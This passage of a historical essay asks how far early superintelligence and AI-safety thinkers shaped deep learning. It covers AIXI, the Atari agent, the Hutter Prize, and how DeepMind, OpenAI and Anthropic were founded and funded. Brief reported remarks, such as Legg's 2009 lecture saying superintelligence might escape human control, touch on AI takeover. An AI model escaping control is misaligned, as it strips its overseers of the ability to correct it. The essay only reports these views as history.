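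Nobody can compute K exactly, so Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a usable test. K also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter had defended the razor partly by pointing out that IQ tests reward it. That shows what the people who write IQ tests consider intelligent, but not that simpler explanations are more often true.

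### Do its authors count as early thinkers?

Hutter and Legg both wrote about superintelligence before 2014, so they count as early writers on the subject. *Universal Intelligence* describes AIXI under the heading "super intelligent agent", and Legg called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. Legg also had closer ties to the singularity community. The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave him a $10,000 prize, and he answered questions about AI risk for LessWrong. The prize shows that people in the community admired his work, but not that they had shaped it. Legg and Hutter built their measure from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, Solomonoff's weights and the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. None of these depends on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

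Jürgen Schmidhuber is harder to classify. He has often said that since his youth he has wanted to build a machine that improves itself until it is smarter than he is, so that he can retire. He hopes for something close to what Good described. Schmidhuber also worked on the theory, including a variant of Solomonoff's weighting that favours programs that run quickly. Legg was at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute, when he and Hutter published their measure. In *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel lists Schmidhuber among the people he questioned about AI risk between 2011 and 2013. This is weak evidence that Schmidhuber belonged to AI-safety circles, because Kruel wanted to know what academics thought and also questioned Michael Littman, a conventional reinforcement learning researcher.

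If Schmidhuber counts as an early thinker, then the early thinkers had a large technical influence, because he helped invent the LSTM. That depends on the definition, so it is more useful to ask whether his hope for self-improving machines affected the LSTM's design. The LSTM solved the problem of the fading error signal, and a researcher with no interest in superintelligence would have had the same reason to solve it. Schmidhuber's hope may well have kept him working on neural networks while they were unpopular, but that would be an influence on his career more than on the method.

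### From AIXI to the Atari games

For years nobody knew whether AIXI could lead to a working program. Veness, Ng and colleagues built one in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) by replacing the two parts of AIXI that were impossible to run. Hutter was a co-author, as was David Silver, who later worked on DeepMind's Atari agent.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaced AIXI's sum over all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, at most 96 in the paper's experiments. The agent mixes the predictions of many such trees and gives simpler trees more weight, as Solomonoff had done with programs. The paper replaced the search through all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Both methods came from outside the theory of AIXI. Other researchers had published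 context tree weighting in 1995 and this kind of tree search in 2006, and Go programs already used the search.

The agent played almost as well as possible in several small games, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a version of poker with three cards. The hardest test was a form of Pacman in which it could not see the maze and instead received 16 bits each round about nearby walls, ghosts and food. It learned to look for food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, nearly 15,000 times as many as the agent received each round in Pacman.

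Joel Veness then moved from Australia to the University of Alberta. He and Legg, who was by then at DeepMind, tried to turn the Legg-Hutter definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). A year later, Veness and three colleagues offered a different kind of test in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). They released software that lets a program play hundreds of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in the game's score as its reward. They proposed tuning a learning method on a few games and then testing it on unseen ones, and used five games for tuning and fifty for testing.

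"The Arcade Learning Environment" cites the theory when it describes its goal, but uses games for measurement. Its introduction lists Hutter's 2005 book, Legg's 2008 thesis and work by Stuart Russell as attempts to formalise "big" artificial intelligence. The paper argues that formal tests such as Legg and Veness's have some potential but need much more work before they can rival a large set of games that people have already designed. The games also have an advantage that no mathematical definition could supply, because their designers had never heard of the researchers' methods and could not have favoured any of them. The scoring does not give simpler games more weight.

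The Arcade Learning Environment quickly became popular. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that most reinforcement learning papers published since the environment's release had used it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls DeepMind's Atari agent one of the environment's high-profile successes. Veness, who by then worked at DeepMind and had a Google email address beginning with "aixi", also co-authored that review.

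Legg had described a similar goal in 2011, when the interviewer who asked him about provably friendly AI also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg replied that "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. Two years later, DeepMind's agent met part of this description by learning seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The researchers used the same design for every game but trained the agent on each one separately, so nothing it learned about Pong could help it with Breakout.

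### What made the Atari agent work

The people and the goal connect AIXI to the Atari agent, but the agent's inner workings have little in common with AIXI. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns through Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan had published in 1992. The agent estimates a number Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it compares its estimate with the target

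r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a shot earns 1 point, the agent values the best next move at 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If its earlier estimate was 4, training raises it towards 5.5. Over many games, knowledge about a reward spreads back to the moves that made it possible.

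A convolutional network takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, and estimates the value of each possible action. The code for the convolutions came from the AlexNet team, whose success was one reason for trying deep networks on games.

Successive screens look almost the same, which makes them poor training examples, and when the agent changes how it plays, it also changes what it sees next. DeepMind's researchers addressed both problems with experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had used in 1993. The agent stores its experiences from the most recent million screens and trains on random samples of them. According to Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), the agent performed much worse without replay.

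The 2013 agent averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player and 6 for the best earlier learning method tested. It also beat the human at Pong and the racing game Enduro. It did far worse than the human at Seaquest, averaging 1,705 points to the human's 28,010, because that game requires long-term planning.

Unlike AIXI, the Atari agent doesn't model how the game works or plan by searching through possible futures, and it has no built-in preference for short programs. It takes the screen as input and picks the action with the highest estimated value. None of the 2013 paper's 26 references is to AIXI or the Legg-Hutter measure. Four are to papers that Veness co-wrote, but one of those introduced the Arcade Learning Environment and two others are about Atari games.

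The better-known version in *Nature*, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015), does cite *Universal Intelligence*. Veness and Legg are among its authors. In the reference list, *Universal Intelligence* comes directly after the Arcade Learning Environment and before a paper on a general game playing contest, which suggests that they cited it for the goal of general competence.

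The rival account, that the agent's working parts came from ordinary machine learning and only the tests and aims came from the theory, is therefore right about the parts. It may overstate the theory's contribution to the tests. In 2010 Yavar Naddaf, one of the four people who released the Arcade Learning Environment, described three of its five ways of representing a game, and Veness still gave Australian addresses that December. Littman and two colleagues had worked on part of the Atari game Pitfall! in 2008, and contests in general game playing had begun by 2005. Without AIXI, somebody would probably still have turned Atari games into a shared test, perhaps a year or two later.

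The same applies to the agent. After TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that DeepMind took as its starting point, researchers tried similar methods on chess and Go with little success, and many decided that backgammon was a special case. Others showed that Q-learning could become unstable when combined with a neural network, so most of the field moved to simpler methods. A group that wanted a general agent had more reason than most to try again. But Martin Riedmiller, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, had been combining neural networks with Q-learning since 2005 and had applied this to control from camera images by 2010. With AlexNet's example and a public set of games, he or someone else could have built a similar agent fairly soon.

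The theory's clearest effect was on a few people's choice of problem. Legg and Veness cared about agents that could learn anything. Veness helped build the standard benchmark, and Legg helped found the laboratory that made it famous. A benchmark counts as technical influence under the definition used here, so the theory had some, but it had almost no influence on the training method. Work on approximating AIXI directly continued separately. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) still relies on context trees and adds logic to them.

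### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

The second possible route starts with the Hutter Prize, a contest that Hutter, Jim Bowery and Matt Mahoney launched in 2006 to compress the first 100 million bytes of the English Wikipedia as far as possible. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that restores it. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) credits Mahoney with setting up the contest and Hutter with paying for it, and says that Hutter became interested in compression for theoretical reasons.

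A compressed file and its decompressor together make a program that prints the text. Solomonoff's scheme gives the most weight to the shortest such program. No general method can find that program, but the contest lets people try to get close to its length and compare their results.

To compress a text well, a program has to predict it well. Suppose the sender and the receiver run the same predictor, which assigns a probability to every possible next character. If the character that comes next was given probability p, the sender needs only about −log₂ p bits to identify it. A character with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The average number of bits per character measures both how well the program predicts and how small the file becomes. At one bit per character, 100 million characters take 100 million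 bits, or 12.5 megabytes at 8 bits per byte.

Neural networks trained to predict text already minimised the same quantity, so researchers could use the prize's text without changing their methods. Alex Graves did so in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). He belonged to the same circle as the theorists, having published with Schmidhuber on handwriting recognition (cited in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*, 2012), and he also co-wrote the Atari paper. Graves trained an LSTM with seven layers and about 21 million connection strengths on most of the text and tested it on the rest. It needed 1.67 bits per character, or 1.33 when it kept learning during the test. The prize winner at the time, a conventional compression program, needed 1.28 bits per character including its own code, or 16 megabytes for the whole text.

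The network could not have won the prize in that form, because its connection strengths alone, at four bytes each, would take up about 85 megabytes, nearly as much as the uncompressed text. An entrant could avoid storing them by having the decompressor train the network from scratch, but Graves was not trying to enter. He wanted a larger and more varied text than the newspaper articles that language researchers normally used. Wikipedia had foreign words, web addresses, formatting marks and articles that stay on one topic for thousands of words.

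Other researchers used the text without following the rules. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls it the "Hutter dataset" and uses the first 90 million bytes for training, the next 5 million for checking progress and the last 5 million for testing. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) describes this split as standard. Results improved steadily. A network in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reached 1.32 bits per character without learning during the test, still worse than the best compression programs. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) lists two other networks at 1.27.

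Hutter's contribution to neural network research was a convenient text file. Researchers who used it did not count the size of the network, although the penalty on size was the part of his contest that came most directly from the theory. Solomonoff's weights and the prize both penalise long programs. Deep learning's later progress came largely from making networks bigger, which the prize's rules would have discouraged.

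One chain of work leads from this text towards GPT. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) introduced a variant of the LSTM and tested it on the prize's text. Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, used a similar network in 2017, and the 2016 paper describes his version as built on its authors' initial work. But the paper used the text only to measure the variant's performance, and another large text would have worked as well. GPT itself used a Transformer instead of an LSTM.

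Anyone who believed Hutter's theory would have had reason to expect a great deal from predicting text, because it held that an agent that could predict its world perfectly would need only planning to act perfectly. Graves did not take that expectation from the prize. After printing several pages of his network's invented Wikipedia articles, he wrote that it seemed futile to expect meaningful language from a machine that had never experienced the sensory world that language describes.

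## Did singularity circles supply the laboratories' founders and money?

When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, few investors would fund a company whose only goal was AGI. He and his co-founders met their first large investor through the Singularity Summit. In 2015, people who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* started OpenAI, partly because they feared what DeepMind might do, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The early AI-safety and singularity thinkers had much more influence on who built these laboratories than on backpropagation or the Transformer. It is harder to say whether deep learning would look very different without that influence, because large technology companies began funding similar research at about the same time.

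### Legg, Hassabis and a lecture in 2009

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer. He came to think there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He also worked for Ben Goertzel, whose company in New York was trying to build a thinking machine. In 2002 he came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he and Goertzel made popular. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997. In 2003 Legg began his doctorate in Lugano under Marcus Hutter.

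One reply in the LessWrong discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes a summary in which a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Legg to AGI. Legg may well have heard the talk, but he names Kurzweil's 1999 book as his source. Which account is right matters more for Yudkowsky's reputation than for the early thinkers' influence as a group. Legg could have picked up the idea from Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or his own employer, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little, though he might have stayed a software engineer without any of the three.

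In 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of DeepMind, treats a lecture Legg gave that year as the company's starting point. Mallaby described the recording to the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. In the lecture, Legg argued that better algorithms, more data and faster computers were leading to an intelligence explosion, and he expected superintelligence by 2030. Towards the end he smiled as he said that it might threaten people and escape their control. When somebody in the audience objected that he had offered no remedy, Legg asked how they could stop it, and giggled.

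Mallaby says that the lecture "caused the foundation of DeepMind". It helped bring Legg and Hassabis together, but by Mallaby's account Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was seventeen. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a games programmer. According to *Book Review*, the blog Millicosm's review of Mallaby's book, programming the characters in his games convinced him that hand-written rules could not lead to powerful AI, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how the brain produces intelligence. He told Mallaby that reality was "screaming" at him to understand it. Mallaby thinks he would have been happy to build AGI at a university if one could have given him the means.

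Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*). But Hassabis shared one of the crowd's assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single project built it. Bostrom had used the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, as in the Manhattan Project, to produce a safe superintelligence.

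The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was an activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis, and the Millicosm reviewer thinks he never believed in superintelligence. According to Barrington's summary in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, the three founders argued in their business plan that problems such as the 2008 financial crisis and feeding a growing population had become too difficult for the human brain, and that AGI was the solution. The plan did not rely on an intelligence explosion.

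So singularity circles produced one of DeepMind's three founders, Legg, whose conviction had lasting effects inside the company. He told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival of AGI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, had joined an AGI discussion group he had started. Hassabis would probably have tried to build AI even if he had never met Legg, but perhaps in a university department and with a narrower stated aim.

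### Who got Thiel's money for DeepMind?

Peter Thiel was a natural person to ask. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he became a key donor to the Singularity Institute between 2004 and 2009. He also ran Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that had invested early in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, partly because they hoped to meet him.

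MIRI's leaders claim credit for the meeting, though without pride. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they write that "we introduced" Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference they had organised. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an extract from Hagey's biography of Altman, credits Yudkowsky personally. According to the Millicosm review, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel.

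Hassabis usually tells the story differently. He has said in interviews that he expected only a minute with Thiel at a party after the summit, so he prepared a remark about chess. He suggested that much of the game's interest comes from the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel, a strong player, was intrigued and invited him back to present the company. This doesn't contradict the other versions, since Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis, who then used the chess remark to interest Thiel.

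The accounts differ on who persuaded Founders Fund to invest. Hagey thinks Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI. But in the interview with Ferriss, Mallaby gives most of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in the fund who had pushed it to put more and more money into SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Other partners disliked the idea of backing a company in London, and Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

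Each writer gives the largest role to the people he or she was writing about. Mallaby spent many hours with Hassabis and says he loves him. Hagey was tracing the relationship between Thiel, Altman and Yudkowsky, and MIRI was describing its own past. Still, their accounts mostly agree. Somebody from MIRI, most likely Yudkowsky, brought the founders to Thiel, and Nosek then did much of the work of getting the money. This agreement is a little weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers may have relied on the same few people's memories.

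Founders Fund also made the investment easier by letting individual partners follow their own convictions, which was unusual. Thiel thought that voting on each company would produce a portfolio of unobjectionable start-ups. At an ordinary firm, the colleagues who objected to DeepMind's London location could have voted the investment down.

Mallaby says the first investment in DeepMind was $2 million at a $4 million valuation, and that it bought half the company. That share is right if the $4 million included the new money. Otherwise, DeepMind was worth $6 million after the investment and the fund owned a third.

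Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds. He took no part in the first, as he has pointed out, though people often name him beside Thiel as an original backer. His fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, which would have been worth about $6.5 million when Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. Musk also took a small stake. Some of the later money came from outside singularity circles, including an investment by Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing.

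### Why DeepMind sold itself

DeepMind's difficulty raising money is the best evidence that Thiel's circle mattered. Mallaby says most investors in 2010 thought DeepMind's idea was nuts, because AI could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat. Before Founders Fund, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, a financier whom Mallaby calls eccentric. Gammon told Mallaby that AGI had a "deeply religious aspect" and amounted to finding God's algorithm. His example shows that people could be willing to fund AGI for reasons other than belief in the singularity, though his own reason was hardly more conventional.

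Even at Founders Fund, the partners became harder to convince as the sums grew. They asked what product DeepMind would sell. Hassabis thought the question missed the point, since AGI would transform every product. Nosek kept promising that the fund would lead the next round, but it backed out of leading the third round at the last minute and invested a smaller sum.

The LessWrong reviewer draws a slightly different account from the same book, in which Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The two accounts could both be true if Thiel lost interest and his partners still contributed. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anybody could think AI too mainstream in 2012, but AlexNet had just won the ImageNet contest, and an investor who looked for ideas that others rejected might reasonably have noticed that AI was becoming more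 accepted.

Hassabis was by then spending about half his time raising money in California, and he hated it. Musk boasted to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about his stake in DeepMind, and Google became interested in buying the company. Musk made his own bid, supposedly to keep the technology safe for humanity. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to realize that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google largely because it could supply enough computing power.

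The founders' beliefs about AGI also influenced the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014. They asked for an oversight board that would keep the technology safe, and Suleyman pressed hardest for it. The board had little lasting effect and no longer exists. Mallaby estimates that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the following decade, about 5,000 times Founders Fund's first cheque. Money from singularity circles kept the company going for its first three years or so, but Google paid for most of the work it became known for.

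### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

Fear of superintelligence played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn. The conference brought people who worried about superintelligence together with leading AI researchers, including Hassabis. Soon afterwards Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research.

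In an essay of February 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second essay he thanked several people for reading the drafts, including Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, and Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic.

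Altman's private messages from that year, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, are better evidence than later recollections. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether people could stop the development of AI, and that they almost certainly could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he sent Musk a plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. The plan was for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and treat safety as a basic requirement.

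Altman, like Vinge, argued that somebody else would always take the next step. Vinge had wanted to enhance people instead of building AI, but Altman concluded that he should build it himself. The rival he had in mind was Google, which owned DeepMind, and Musk distrusted both companies. The two sides shared the singleton idea. Hassabis thought one careful project was the safest arrangement, and Musk was afraid of DeepMind for that reason. In early 2016 Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

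Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX in 2015. Mallaby writes that they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. He also writes that Musk was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google. At a party, Page had called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying that machines might replace humanity. The journalist Cade Metz, in remarks summarised by Wharton, also sees mixed motives among OpenAI's founders in general. They said that if somebody was going to build powerful AI, it had better be them, and Metz thinks ambition and ego underlay the argument.

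Musk and Altman wanted a laboratory for AGI in particular because they thought AGI was possible, near and dangerous. In 2014 and 2015 both men named Bostrom as a writer who had made the case. Resentment and ambition may explain why Musk paid for a laboratory, but they do not explain the choice of AGI, since he could have challenged Google in another business.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud computing business and others, but it received much less. OpenAI has since said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had interviewed Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy four years earlier, added $30 million because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled risk. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and from then on OpenAI relied mainly on commercial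 money.

The founders also read what rationalists wrote about them. In December 2015 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's promise to share its work openly. He worried that if AI improved suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help whoever was least careful. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet and was now OpenAI's research director, responded to the article in an email in January 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The blog post was probably not decisive, because commercial competition later gave OpenAI a stronger reason for secrecy. But the exchange shows that people deciding how to run a deep learning laboratory had encountered an argument about an intelligence explosion.

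### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

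Altman knew what had motivated him in 2015, so his testimony is some evidence. But he wrote the post seven years later, when Yudkowsky was publicly arguing that companies like Altman's should stop. The post is partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, since it thanks him for speeding up what he most wants to prevent. Altman, as the head of an AI company, also benefits if his best-known critic shares responsibility for the company's existence.

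Altman's writings from 2015 support a weaker version of the claim. He recommended Bostrom and asked the head of MIRI to comment on his drafts. Bostrom had worked closely with Yudkowsky's ideas for a decade, so Yudkowsky could have influenced Altman without Altman reading much of him.

Hagey suggests a second path, in which Thiel and Altman's conversations about DeepMind's progress fed into the plan for OpenAI. If Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind to Thiel, and worry about DeepMind led to OpenAI, then he contributed to OpenAI in two ways, by spreading the idea of AGI and by helping to create its rival, DeepMind. "Critical" is a fair word if it covers both contributions, but it would be an exaggeration if it meant that Altman and Musk had been following Yudkowsky's advice, because he thought nobody should build AGI before knowing how to make it safe.

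### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety and direction. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed some months later.

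Tallinn had supported MIRI since its early years. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members had come to see AI risk as one of the most important problems, largely because of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. Most of Anthropic's first $700 million therefore came from people the early thinkers had influenced.

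But the money was much easier to replace in 2021 than in 2010. Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's most successful research, including GPT-3, and commercial investors were already interested in language models. Without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, the founders would probably still have had a company, though they might have had less money in their first two years, or investors who cared less about safety. Google and Amazon later invested billions.

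### What the large companies were already buying

Deep learning would not have lacked money for long even if nobody had funded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started the project that became Google Brain. The following year their group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion connections on 10 million still images from YouTube. One of the network's units learned to respond to cats, although the images had no labels.

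In December 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned the company they had set up after AlexNet. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu bid. DeepMind also bid, but it had little cash, offered shares instead and soon dropped out. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013, and that December Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory. These companies wanted to recognise speech, sort photographs and choose advertisements. AlexNet and the speech results gave them enough commercial reason to pay, whatever their executives thought about superintelligence.

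Google is an imperfect comparison, however. It had helped to fund Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, and in December 2012 it hired Kurzweil to work on understanding language. Page talked about machines succeeding humanity with an enthusiasm close to Moravec's. Google's interest in ambitious AI research may therefore have come partly from the early thinkers too. Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook had no comparable connection, yet they were bidding for the same people.

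Founders Fund decided to back DeepMind in 2010, about two years before the auction of Hinton's company. Legg and Hassabis might well have stopped for lack of money without Thiel, but by 2013 Google or Facebook would have been glad to hire them and most of the people DeepMind recruited. The introduction at the Singularity Summit therefore brought forward the creation of a well-funded group working on general learning agents by perhaps two or three years, but it probably did not speed up deep learning itself.

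One reason to think the effect was larger is that the companies rushing to buy deep learning teams in 2012 and 2013 were not offering to fund an independent company with AGI as its goal. Hassabis was still struggling to raise money in those years. If he and Legg had joined Facebook, they might have spent their time improving photo tags. DeepMind entered Google as several dozen researchers with a shared aim and a bargaining position, and could keep its own leaders and research plan. Researchers hired individually would have found this much harder.

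### Which results depended on these laboratories?

Without DeepMind, someone else would probably have built an equivalent of its early Atari agent fairly soon. A better candidate for work that depended on DeepMind is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with the tree search that Go programs already used. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself.

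In a 2026 conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hassabis called games the "perfect proving ground" for algorithms and said AlphaGo was maybe the start of the modern AI era. Other researchers would choose AlexNet or the Transformer. But AlphaGo convinced many people that reinforcement learning could do more than play old video games.

Other groups were already working on parts of the problem. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had studied reinforcement learning and Go at the University of Alberta before he joined DeepMind. Two researchers in Edinburgh trained a convolutional network to predict expert Go moves in 2014. Facebook's Go program, Darkforest, reached the level of a strong amateur by the beginning of 2016. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had a program beating professionals a year later, but its engineers had been able to read DeepMind's paper, so we can't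 tell how long they would have taken without it. Facebook or an academic group with a large company's computers would probably have beaten the best human players within a few years. DeepMind did it first because it had Silver's experience, Google's hardware and a chief executive who had been thinking about board games since early childhood.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, may owe more to DeepMind. Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but reading its sequence is cheap, and biologists have collected sequences of the same protein from thousands of related species. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein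 evolves, and a program can use this pattern to infer that they are close in space. With enough such pairs, it can work out the shape.

Biologists had used paired mutations for years, and a group in Chicago led by Jinbo Xu had applied deep residual networks to them by 2016, although the Millicosm review presents this as DeepMind's strategy. DeepMind built a much better network, partly from Transformer-like attention, and put a large, well-paid team on a problem that earned no advertising revenue. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 did far better than every other entry, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. A group at the University of Washington came close the next year, after hearing DeepMind describe its method. No university team was near that result in 2020, so without DeepMind biologists might have waited several years longer for predictions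 this accurate.

OpenAI built GPT-3 and, with DeepMind, developed an early form of RLHF. Its rivalry with Google may have mattered as much as either of these contributions. Google had invented the Transformer and built its own chat systems, but it had been slow to release them. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that once the public had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months later, Hassabis told him that it was "wartime". Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge.

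Without OpenAI, Google or another company would eventually have released a popular chat assistant, since the method was public and the product was useful. It might have taken another year or two, and companies might have spent less in the meantime. All three laboratories in the race over ChatGPT owed something to the early thinkers. DeepMind's Legg had come from their circle, OpenAI's Altman and Musk had read Bostrom, and Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round. The early thinkers may therefore have affected deep learning most by getting companies to turn it into products sooner.

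### MIRI's regret

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MIRI now regards some of its effects "with ambivalence or regret". Their examples are the introduction of DeepMind's founders to their first major funder and Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI. MIRI says on its website that its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency".

This is awkward for the institute to admit, which makes the story of the introduction more believable. But MIRI's leaders know no better than anyone else what would have happened without it. Regret also implies that one's actions mattered, and an organisation may find it easier to believe that it helped cause a disaster than that the disaster would have come anyway.

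Members of LessWrong still argue about how much blame MIRI deserves. The opening post of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that MIRI's plan to build a friendly superintelligence "predictably inspired" DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. One reply distinguishes that plan from MIRI's talks, introductions and public warnings. Its writer doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guesses that he expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group with no bearing on his own work, since DeepMind used quite different methods. The writer sees a strong initial case that drawing so much attention to superintelligence made it arrive sooner, but notes that the same attention helped create the field of alignment.

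The reply is more convincing about DeepMind. Altman's emails mention Google as the competitor to beat, and Hassabis was planning his company before he met Yudkowsky, so little suggests that either man was racing MIRI. But Altman and Musk did act on the warnings, though not in the way Yudkowsky wanted. MIRI could have published all its warnings without introducing anyone to Thiel, but refusing to make the introduction would not have stopped Musk from reading *Superintelligence*.

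## Did forecasts of computing power lead to the scaling of models?

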